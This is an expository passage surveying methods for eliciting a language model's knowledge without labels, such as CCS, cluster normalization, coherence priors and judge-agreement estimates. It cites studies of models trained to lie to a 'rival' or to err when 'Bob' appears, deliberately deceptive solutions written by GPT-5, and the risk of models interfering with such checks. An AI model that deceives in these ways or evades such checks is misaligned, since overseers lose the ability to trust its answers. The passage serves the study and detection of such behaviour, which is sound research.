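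Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as the model's own answers without examples, to provide rough labels for picking a more balanced training set. They did not test this. The rough labels could also follow a more salient feature, and the new training set would then be balanced for that feature rather than for truth.

### Questions without a right answer

The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political value statements, such as one saying that the law should treat gun ownership as part of personal liberty. Ideally, a method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and value statements scores in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from the math:

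relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

Here G is the set of scores for the math solutions, P is the set for the political statements, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Suppose half of the math solutions score 1 and half score −1. Relative confidence is 1 if every political statement scores 0, and 0.5 if the political statements are also split evenly between 1 and −1. If every political statement scores 4, relative confidence falls to 0.11, because the scores mainly separate politics from math.

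With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence below 0.6. If the math and political scores have the same average, a value of 0.6 means that the political scores are spread about 82 percent as widely as the math scores. Each of these methods therefore either was at least about that confident on politics, relative to math, or gave the two subjects different average scores.

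The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly sorted the examples by subject. Bootstrapping did well on the math but labeled all the politically liberal answers as correct. An ensemble of PCA components had low accuracy on the math and didn't avoid either problem well enough to make up for it.

The probe trained with labels did much better. Its labels included a target of 0.5 for every political statement, so its success shows only that the activations distinguish value statements from math, which is easy, and not that they encode how uncertain the model is. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic. A harder and more useful test would mix questions on the same subject that the model can and cannot answer.

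### Normalizing within groups

Laurito and colleagues had already proposed a way to remove distracting features before training a probe. In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", a probe could pass the consistency test by tracking aw, the product of the text's answer a and the added word w. Among the texts that end in "Banana", w is always 1, so aw equals a. Subtracting the average of the texts that share an answer therefore removes aw from this group. Truth remains as long as the group contains both favorable and unfavorable reviews.

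Cluster normalization finds such groups even when the distraction is unknown. For each contrast pair, it averages the activations of the two halves. This largely cancels out truth and the word "positive" or "negative", which differ between the halves, but leaves the added word, which is in both. A clustering program then groups similar averages, and the method normalizes each group separately. The table shows the resulting accuracy, in percent, on film reviews with Mistral 7B, a model from 2023.

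| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Laurito and colleagues also found that the original problem was milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With Mistral 7B and ordinary normalization, only a few CCS probes tracked Alice's stated opinion. In the experiment where Alice avoided the word "company", CCS was highly accurate with both kinds of normalization on all three models they tried.

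Cluster normalization did not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, accuracy was about 65 percent with a plain prompt and 76 percent with one that introduced a careful professor, whichever normalization the researchers used. There was no distracting feature for cluster normalization to remove, and they say it cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

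When Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on the math problems with a professor's answer, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. This may be because the distraction was harder to find by clustering. The word "banana" appears in half of the prompts, but the professor's number changes from prompt to prompt. The distraction is whether that number matches the first solution or the second, and prompts that share this relation may not otherwise have similar activations.

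Laurito and colleagues allowed groups of as few as five pairs, which could also cause problems. If the answers are balanced overall and the grouping is independent of them, a group of five has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only one answer. Normalization would then remove truth from that group, as it does from a one-sided dataset.

### Combining many probes

Even if truth is not the most salient feature, it might be among the top few hundred. Canavan and colleagues therefore built ensembles from 128 or 256 random probes or PCA components and tried two ways of weighting them.

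The first method uses consensus, adding the probes one at a time and reversing any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This stops the probes from canceling one another out, but it doesn't require or provide any knowledge of the truth. If most of the probes respond to the professor's answer, the ensemble will too.

The second weights each probe by its AUROC on the labeled easy task, in proportion to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1). A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance, but if the other 255 probes are all at chance, it has only about 18 percent of the total weight. Probes along directions where the activations vary more also produce larger scores, which gives them more influence. Rescaling the probes to have equal variance made the results worse on the problems with a professor's answer.

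Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe to minimize a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. In principle, the hard examples would show which features matter for the task, and the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones. The ensembles and the combined probe sometimes outperformed the other methods, but none of them consistently did well.

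### What easy labels can rule out

Labels from an easier task can exclude a false candidate only if that candidate gives wrong answers on that task. The number comparisons that Canavan and colleagues used may exclude very few false candidates. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamined published probes that were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller than another. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, where 0.5 is chance, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

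A probe that detects only whether the first number is larger would be right about every statement in the first set and wrong about every statement in the second, so training on both sets removes that shortcut. Probes trained this way scored 0.97 on whether Spanish words had been translated correctly into English, although the training data contained no translations. But variety may not always be enough. In preliminary tests on the math problems with distractions, Canavan and colleagues got similar results when they added more labeled datasets to the number comparisons.

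"Quirky" models allow a stricter test because researchers know when these models will give wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, created 12 datasets and trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt but answer truthfully when "Alice" appeared instead. In the hardest test, a probe trained on easy questions in Alice's prompts must find the correct answers to hard questions in Bob's.

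The best probe, which used labeled contrast pairs, recovered 75 percent of the AUROC gap between the truthful and untruthful prompts. This is good evidence that easy labels can help researchers find knowledge that a model's answers leave out.

EleutherAI tried to improve on these probes by combining several criteria. Its method rewards consistency under negation, similar scores for paraphrases of the same statement, high variance, and separation of labeled true and false examples. In the hardest test, the best settings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.630 for labels alone and 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs. The negation term made the results worse. EleutherAI concluded that the extra criteria did not convincingly improve the probes.

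*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to isolate a further weakness of training a probe only where a model is truthful. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same for allies and always opposite for rivals, so labels from ally prompts alone cannot show which of the two a probe has learned.

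In a model trained to play this game, final-layer probes trained on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, which means they ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000, but they had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the bit, since it appeared in the prompt. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the bit was still recoverable.

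The choice of layer may explain much of the difference between this result and the one from the quirky models. In Jayabahu's experiments, probes trained on ally prompts also reached 1.000 at earlier layers and reversed only at later layers, closer to the model's answer. Later layers can also work better than earlier ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 they rated negated statements almost exactly backwards, and handled them well only from the middle layers on.

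Labels can help more when researchers choose examples that separate truth from specific competing features. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes on characters who hold false beliefs. Several earlier probes fell below chance when truth conflicted with both text likelihood and instruction-following. A probe trained on examples that separated truth from these two features scored at least 0.900 AUROC across three models. Its designers had to know what the competing features were, and someone facing an unfamiliar task may not know them.

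### Failures that leave no trace

People most need unsupervised elicitation when they have no correct answers, which is also when they cannot check whether it worked. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using it to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method tracked something other than the truth, such as how polite the systems' reports were, its labels could still be confident and consistent, and people couldn't detect the problem from its score on GSM8K. They might discover the mistake only after serious harm.

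They recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in real use. As of December 2026, no later paper appears to have reported a method that passes their three tests. The tests don't cover fine-tuning, consistency conditions richer than those of CCS and bootstrapping, or models that deliberately interfere with the search, so they don't rule out a better method. Passing them also wouldn't guarantee success on a real task, which may contain a distracting feature that nobody thought to include in the tests.

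## Where does the information come from when there are no labels?

Many sets of answers fit the same unlabeled questions. When CCS or ICM recovers the correct set, it must therefore be relying on something beyond the questions themselves, such as an assumption about the data or what a model learned in training.

### One set of pictures, many sets of factors

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a result of this kind for images. Suppose a program draws pictures from a few independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness. A disentangled representation has a separate number for each factor, and researchers had hoped a network could learn one from the pictures alone.

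Let z₁ be the size and z₂ the brightness, scaled so that each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These two numbers are also independent and follow standard bell curves, but each one mixes size and brightness. An object with z = (1, 1) has u = (1.41, 0). Increasing only its size, to z = (2, 1), changes both new numbers, to u = (2.12, 0.71). A program that started from u₁ and u₂ could compute the size as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and the brightness as (u₁ − u₂)/√2, then draw exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies, so we couldn't tell from any number of pictures which program drew them.

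Temperature and humidity had this ambiguity in the weather example. The theorem extends it to any two or more independent factors with a probability density, even if rotating them would change their distribution. The proof reshapes each factor into a bell curve, rotates the result, and then reverses the reshaping. Infinitely many rotations mix all the factors, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

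Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be solved. For example, if every measurement is a weighted sum of independent factors that don't follow bell curves, a method can recover the factors. But it succeeds because someone has restricted the form of the solution and the restriction is true of the data.

They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple images, using six methods that encourage separate factors. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random start. Scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a network reconstructs images, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings chosen with labels on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another only 59 percent of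 the time.

### What unlabeled data can add

If a few labels are available, unlabeled data might reduce how many more a learner needs. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, studied a learner that knows exactly how the inputs are distributed, as if it had unlimited unlabeled data. It must find a cutoff on a line that separates two classes. For smooth distributions, knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about two at most. For a 95 percent chance of an error below 1 percent, 185 labels are enough with this knowledge, compared with 300 without it.

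The labeled points leave a gap in which the cutoff could be anywhere. The saving comes from knowing the distribution, which lets a learner place its guess so that half of the gap's probability lies on each side. Clusters in the data don't help any further, because stretching some parts of the line and squeezing others can spread the points evenly without changing their order or their labels.

Ben-David and colleagues proved a similar limit for classes made up of several intervals and conjectured that one holds for every kind of rule. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) challenges the common belief that unlabeled data brings only a marginal saving without further assumptions, so the general question is less settled than the case of a cutoff.

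Another popular assumption is that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few examples. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can mislead even when each class forms a single cluster. In one example with two bell curves of different widths, cutting at the sparsest point causes about a quarter more errors than the best cutoff. With two equally wide curves whose centers are close together, the best cutoff is at the densest point. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, describe experiments in which unlabeled examples help in some situations and not in others.

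*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) makes stronger assumptions and obtains stronger guarantees. It calls two examples neighbors if small changes, such as cropping a photograph, can make them identical. Its expansion condition requires each class to be well connected. Any subset with up to half of a class's probability must have a neighborhood that either has at least c times the subset's probability, where c > 1, or covers the whole class. The paper also assumes that the true classes are well separated, so that small changes move at most a fraction μ of examples into another class.

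Under these conditions, a classifier that gives neighbors the same label as consistently as possible, while using every label often enough, has an error of at most

max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ.

With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.01, the error is at most 3 percent. But a classifier that finds the right groups and gives them the wrong names still counts as correct. It might call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, which is the same sign ambiguity as in CCS.

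Pseudo-labels can supply the names. If they are wrong for less than a third of each class, and small subsets expand by a factor of more than 3, training on them while keeping neighbors consistent gives an error of at most

[2/(c − 1)] · (pseudo-label error) + [2c/(c − 1)] · μ.

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and one over the largest error rate in any class. If 10 percent of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, the expansion factor is 6 and μ is 0.001, the error falls to at most 4.2 percent, because correctly labeled neighbors outnumber the mislabeled ones. This relies on Wei and colleagues' assumption that the boundaries between well-connected groups are the boundaries between true classes. If adding "Banana" or "Shed" split the film reviews into two disconnected groups, neither class would be connected and the guarantee would not apply.

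### Coherence as a short description

For a language model, training on text could supply the missing link between questions and answers. Qiu and colleagues develop this idea into a theory. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers a₁, …, a_n as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(a_n | a₁, …, a_{n−1}),

where P is the model's probability for each answer, given its question and the earlier answers. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. If the model's probabilities are consistent, the order of the questions doesn't matter. Real language models satisfy this only approximately, and Qiu and colleagues have no bound on the error.

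Coherence also measures how briefly one can describe the answers. An efficient code gives short codewords to probable messages and long ones to improbable messages, so a message with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. For example, a set of answers with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and its coherence is −3. Maximizing coherence therefore means finding the answers with the shortest description under the model.

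Here are three yes-or-no questions. Is the blood in your veins blue? Does blood turn red only when it meets the air? Is all the blood inside your body red? The correct answers are no, no and yes, but people who hold a popular misconception would answer yes, yes and no. The table shows made-up probabilities for two models, one trained on medical textbooks and the other on everyday conversation.

| Answers | Textbook model | Bits | Conversation model | Bits |
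|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, yes (true) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| yes, yes, no (misconception) | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| each of the other six sets | 0.033 | 4.91 | 0.033 | 4.91 |

The textbook model gives the true answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.917 and 0.955 in turn, which multiply to 0.70. Maximizing coherence selects the truth with this model and the misconception with the other model. The questions, the logic and the search are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior, the probabilities each model assigned before the search began.

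Coherence can also correct a prior's errors if the errors are inconsistent with one another. In an example adapted from Qiu and colleagues, a model gives the correct answers to two questions a joint probability of 0.3. Each question also has two wrong answers, and each of the four pairs of wrong answers has a probability of 0.175. On either question alone, each wrong answer has a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.3 for the correct one. But the correct pair is more probable than any other pair, so scoring the answers together selects it.

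### Debate, bootstrapping and ICM

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others. In the long run, the sampler visits each set of answers with a frequency proportional to P^β, so a large β concentrates the search on the most probable sets.

They describe debate as an exact instance of this. Two copies of a model argue for and against a claim, and each rewrites its argument in response to the other. If the debaters take turns, this is Gibbs sampling with two questions. But in the published algorithm, both reply simultaneously, each to the other's previous argument. The arguments then form two separate exchanges, and in the long run the two current arguments are statistically independent instead of jointly coherent. Their version also has no judge, so even a coherent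 pair of arguments doesn't show whether the claim is true.

A simple form of bootstrapping generates answers one after another, each based on all the earlier ones. At β = 1, this draws each set of answers with exactly its joint probability, so the conversation model would return the misconception half the time and the truth 30 percent of the time. This method approximates Gibbs sampling well only when β is close to 1, but finding the most coherent answers requires a large β.

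In the blood example, ICM's mutual predictability ranks the true answers and the misconception in the same order as coherence does. But under the textbook model it separates them by only 1.0 bit, compared with 2.8 for coherence, because it measures how well the answers fit together and gives less weight to how probable the whole set is.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns learning with N labeled examples and a prior P over complete sets of answers. The learner chooses the set π with the highest value of

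(accuracy on the labeled examples) − √{[−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)]/(2N)}.

The penalty is larger for answers with a longer description. Let Q be any distribution over sets of answers, A(Q) the average accuracy of a set drawn from Q, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. If log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the average description length of sets drawn from Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

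accuracy ≥ A(Q) − √[2 log₂(1/δ)/N] − √[(2 + o(1))/(N log₂(1/δ))] · [H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)].

The o(1) term vanishes as δ shrinks. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is the average number of bits needed to describe a set drawn from Q with the best possible code. KL(Q‖P) is the number of extra bits needed when the code is based on P instead. (The published theorem has the opposite sign before H(Q), but the proof leads to the version above.)

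Only the KL term depends on the prior P, so the guarantee is best when P is as close as possible to Q. Qiu and colleagues take Q to be the distribution that generates the correct answers, and argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation to it. On this view, the supervision comes from the training text, and methods such as ICM apply it to new questions.

The theorem guarantees nothing without labels, and its guarantee is weak even with them. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the model assigns each correct answer a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones. Describing the full set of correct answers then takes 152 bits. If "much larger" means ten times larger, log₂(1/δ) is 1,520, and reducing just the first penalty to 10 percentage points takes about 304,000 labeled examples, far more than there are questions.

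Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, because one could subtract any amount from a valid bound and get another that a different method maximizes. They have not compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment.

### The case without labels

Methods such as ICM maximize coherence without an explicit term for accuracy on labeled examples. To justify this, Qiu and colleagues start from an identity. Let b be the known answers in the training data and a the answers to new questions. Then

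log₂ P(a | b) + log₂ P(b) = log₂ P(a) + log₂ P(b | a).

Since b is fixed, choosing the most probable a given b means choosing new answers that are probable in themselves and make the known answers easy to predict. The known answers therefore still influence the choice, even though the search uses only new questions.

According to Conjecture 5.9, maximizing coherence alone becomes equivalent to optimizing the theorem's penalized objective as the data grow, provided that the number of new questions is chosen correctly. The suggested number is about the number of relevant training examples, because too many new questions could outweigh what the model has learned. The supporting argument relies on two unproved approximations, one of which is that total training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors.

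The larger difficulty is that human writing contains common misconceptions, so even a model that fits it almost perfectly can score one above the truth. Qiu and colleagues reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict the training data and so start with a lower score, and that better reasoning exposes hidden contradictions. They leave open whether this is enough to identify the truth.

They also propose that the prior is good enough if the true answers have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from it. The blood example shows that this condition isn't sufficient. Under the conversation model, the average set takes 2.00 bits and the true set takes 1.74, so the condition holds. But the misconception takes only 1.00 bit, so it is still chosen over the true set.

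### Preliminary experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested Gibbs sampling on GSM8K with Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B Instruct model. In each of 100 runs per setting, the model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 questions, using some of the answered questions as examples for the others. Its accuracy on 200 separate questions rose from about 30 percent to between 38 and 40 percent. Meta reports 44.4 percent for the same model with a different prompt, so the procedure may mainly have helped the model reach its usual level. Qiu and colleagues did not test examples with arbitrary answers, which had accounted for much of the improvement in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments.

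Another experiment tested whether coherence can expose deliberate errors. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and convincing but deliberately wrong ones for groups of about five related math problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. But when Qiu and colleagues measured how much more probable the solutions were together than separately, the honest ones scored higher. They argue that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the instructions didn't require the deceptive solutions in each group to share one false theory.

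They also compared priors by testing how well coherence tracked the ratings of eight chat models. As the prior model grew, agreement improved fastest for priors trained only to predict text and slowest for those trained on human preferences. This fits the theory, but the ratings measure truth only indirectly because they come from LMArena, where people vote for the response they prefer.

Coherence can also reward a shared style, as an experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. The model answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as one from someone who had just lost a job, and revised its answers over 2,048 rounds. The science answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis began to sound like a spiritual invitation. The shared style made the answers more predictable but not more accurate. The researchers describe the setup as lightly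 cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

### Does training favor the truth?

A prior might favor correct answers even when its training text does not, if true answers are easier to learn. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training small language models from scratch on math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability.

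When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. Smaller models showed no such preference. When all errors of a given type followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, depending on the model's size. These figures were below 50 percent mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The models therefore learned the false rule about as readily as the true one.

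One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. It lost to the correct solution, which received 55.6 percent of the probability at the largest of these sizes. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov also varied whether the model could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. When it could, the correct solution's share fell from about 55 percent to about 43 percent.

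Krestnikov measured the total probability of all wrong solutions because comparing the correct one with a single wrong one can be misleading. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among ten wrong ones. The correct solution is ten times as likely as each wrong one, but the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

That split helps a method that returns the most probable answers, however, which is why coherence recovered the correct pair in the two-question example. A shared misconception removes this advantage by concentrating the errors on one set of answers. If the misconception appears in the training text more often than its correction, the most coherent answers will probably be false.

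## When does agreement among judges show who is right?

Judges who share a misconception give the same wrong answers. But suppose at least three judges answer the same questions and make their mistakes independently, so that one judge's error on a question makes another's no more likely. The rates at which they agree are then enough to calculate each judge's accuracy without any labels.

### Three judges and no answer key

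Take a long list of yes-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and judges who are equally accurate on both halves. Code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and let y be the true answer and fᵢ the answer of judge i. The product fᵢy is 1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong, so its average is

aᵢ = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A perfect judge has a = 1, and one who flips a coin has a = 0. We can't calculate aᵢ directly, because we don't know y. But y² is always 1, so the product of two judges' answers is

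fᵢfⱼ = (fᵢy)(fⱼy).

The left side doesn't contain y, so we can average it over all the questions. This average is the correlation cᵢⱼ between the two judges, and it equals their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement. If their errors are independent, the average of the product on the right is the product of the averages, so

cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ.

Three judges give three of these equations. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves

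a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

For example, judges with accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent have a = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The correlations are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

This gives a₁ = 0.8, or 90 percent accuracy. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies.

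However, a₁ could also be −0.8. All three correlations are positive, so the three values of a must have the same sign. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would produce the same agreement. Assuming that most of the judges do better than chance resolves this sign ambiguity.

### What a shared error does

Now suppose that judges 1 and 2 read the same newspaper and pick up some of the same mistakes. They are still 90 and 80 percent accurate, but they are both wrong on 5 percent of the questions instead of the 2 percent expected if their errors were independent. They now agree 80 percent of the time, so c₁₂ rises to 0.6. The formula gives a₁² = 0.8, so judge 1 appears to be 94.7 percent accurate.

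The problem is worse if all three judges get their answers from the newspaper. Suppose the newspaper is right on 60 percent of the questions, and the judges independently misremember its answers 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time.

| Situation | True accuracies (%) | Estimated accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90, 80, 70 | 90, 80, 70 |
| Judges 1 and 2 share some errors | 90, 80, 70 | 94.7, 83.5, 67.9 |
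| All three repeat the newspaper | 58, 56, 54 | 90, 80, 70 |

In the last row, the formula measures how well the judges remember the newspaper. Their answers exactly match the pattern of three independent judges, and each judge beats chance, so the assumption used to choose the sign is true. The method recovers whatever common cause makes the judges agree, which may be the truth or a shared misconception.

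### From patient records to neural networks

Two judges are too few even if their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, but also 98 and 75 percent. Three are just enough. If we allow any share of "yes" answers and let each judge's accuracy differ between "yes" and "no" questions, there are seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight possible answer patterns supply seven independent numbers. That leaves nothing over to check the assumption. In the balanced case, a fourth judge provides a check, because independence requires

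c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃.

Four judges who all repeat the same newspaper would still pass.

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) addressed this problem for medical records, where observers may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each observer's error rates as if the guess were correct, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps. Many later methods add details such as the difficulty of each question, but *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that they typically keep the independence assumption.

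The algorithm can also get stuck in a poor solution. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, offer a more direct method for any number of judges. They arrange the covariances between judges in a matrix whose entries off the diagonal are

qᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ(1 − b²),

where b is the share of "yes" questions minus the share of "no" questions, and each judge's accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds. An unbalanced list of questions shrinks all these entries by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the judges. The main eigenvector of the matrix, once its diagonal follows the same pattern, is proportional to the values of a and can serve as a set of voting weights. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, also use the joint answers of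 three judges at a time to estimate the accuracies themselves.

Parisi and colleagues then added a "cartel" of judges who try to match a target of their own instead of the truth. They found that their method still works if the cartel is small enough, but how small it must be depends on how closely its members match the target. Suppose six honest judges are 70 percent accurate, and three cartel members match a target unrelated to the truth 95 percent of the time. The strength of each group's pattern is the sum of its squared values of a, which is 6 × 0.4² = 0.96 for the honest judges and 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 for the cartel. Like PCA on contrast pairs, the method finds the most salient pattern, so the main eigenvector would describe the cartel even though the honest judges outnumber it two to one.

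The "judges" can also be parts of a single input. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) estimates a model's error on unlabeled data by splitting each input into three parts that are independent once the correct class is known. The parts must carry information about the class, and the model's loss must be a sum of separate contributions from them. Differences in handwriting style can break the independence, because one part of a handwritten 4 gives clues about the style of the rest. Steinhardt and Liang show that independence within each style is enough if the parts also distinguish the styles.

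The method recovers the classes but not which digit each one represents. The ten digits can be assigned to the classes in 3,628,800 ways, and the method chooses the assignment that makes the model look most accurate.

Other methods obtain extra equations in different ways. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes applying the same medical tests to several populations. Two tests and two populations give six observed numbers and six unknowns, which is enough to solve for the unknowns if the disease is more common in one population and each test is equally accurate in both. The paper also describes how Platanios and colleagues search for the error rates that best explain the observed agreement, and it adds logical constraints between the categories the classifiers predict.

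*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that the solution of Platanios and colleagues for independent classifiers can show when the judges' errors are not independent. A judge's accuracy on a finite test is always a fraction, but the solution can contain a square root that doesn't simplify to one. In the newspaper example, a₁ is √0.8, so the errors cannot have been exactly independent on that test. This check is sensitive but not very useful, because even judges who never communicate will seldom have exactly independent errors on a finite list of questions.

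Disagreement is informative even without the independence assumption. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) observes that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, whereas complete agreement rules out nothing. The three judges in the first example disagree on 49 percent of the questions. At least one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't be above 83.7 percent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses such limits to detect when at least one judge must be below a required standard. These alarms have no false positives, but judges who agree on every mistake will never trigger one.

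### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have debated whether beliefs are more likely to be true when they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, traces much of the recent debate to an example C. I. Lewis gave in 1946, in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but together they make the story probable, because witnesses telling false stories would be unlikely to choose the same one from so many possibilities.

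Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 10 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If two witnesses name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²/99) ≈ 0.55.

Three witnesses who agree are right 93 percent of the time, but only if wrong answers are scattered among different suspects. If each witness instead names a notorious but innocent burglar 45 percent of the time, two witnesses who agree are right less than 5 percent of the time, which is less often than either is alone.

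Lewis thought that each report needed at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent reports need none, because truth would be the only good explanation for enough agreement. Michael Huemer and later Olsson proved that this is false under the standard definitions. Let rᵢ be the probability of report i if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For independent reports,

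odds after two reports = prior odds × r₁ × r₂.

If neither report changes the odds by itself, both ratios are 1, so the two reports together don't change the odds either. If each report doubles the odds, ten reports multiply them by 1,024.

Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the proof but disputes what it shows. He once noticed a curious shadow in his young son's bedroom. Later his son said something like "snake", and then his daughter did too. He dismissed each event on its own, but together they made him search the room, where he found a snake. Poston argues that learning that reports fit together can make each of them relevant for the first time. However, each event may already have been very weak evidence of a snake, as Lewis would require.

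Two further results show that more coherence does not always mean a higher probability of truth, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found pairs of stories, each made up of three claims, where the witnesses' reliability determines which story is more probable. So no ranking of the stories by coherence alone can be right in every case. Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who make the same claim. Any measure of coherence that varies with the claim's prior probability will sometimes give the higher score to the case that is less likely to be true.

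One popular measure of agreement divides the probability that two claims are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. When two witnesses make the same claim, the score is 100 if the claim's prior probability is 1 percent and 2 if it is 50 percent. If each report is nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the two reports raise the probability of the 1 percent claim to 45 percent and that of the 50 percent claim to 99 percent. The measure gives higher scores to agreement on surprising claims, but those claims also start out less probable.

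Some philosophers accept these results and defend a weaker link between coherence and truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all established measures, the more coherent case is usually more probable. Others question the premises. Huemer now rejects the standard definition of independence, and several philosophers argue that a fair comparison should hold more things fixed. Olsson replies that holding enough things fixed would make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

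Olsson and Stefan Schubert also showed that in some cases, more coherence makes it more probable that the sources are reliable, although Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence guarantees this in general. The three-judge formula is one of the favorable cases. We can use it to infer reliability from agreement, but only if we assume that the judges are independent and mostly better than chance.

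### Larger juries

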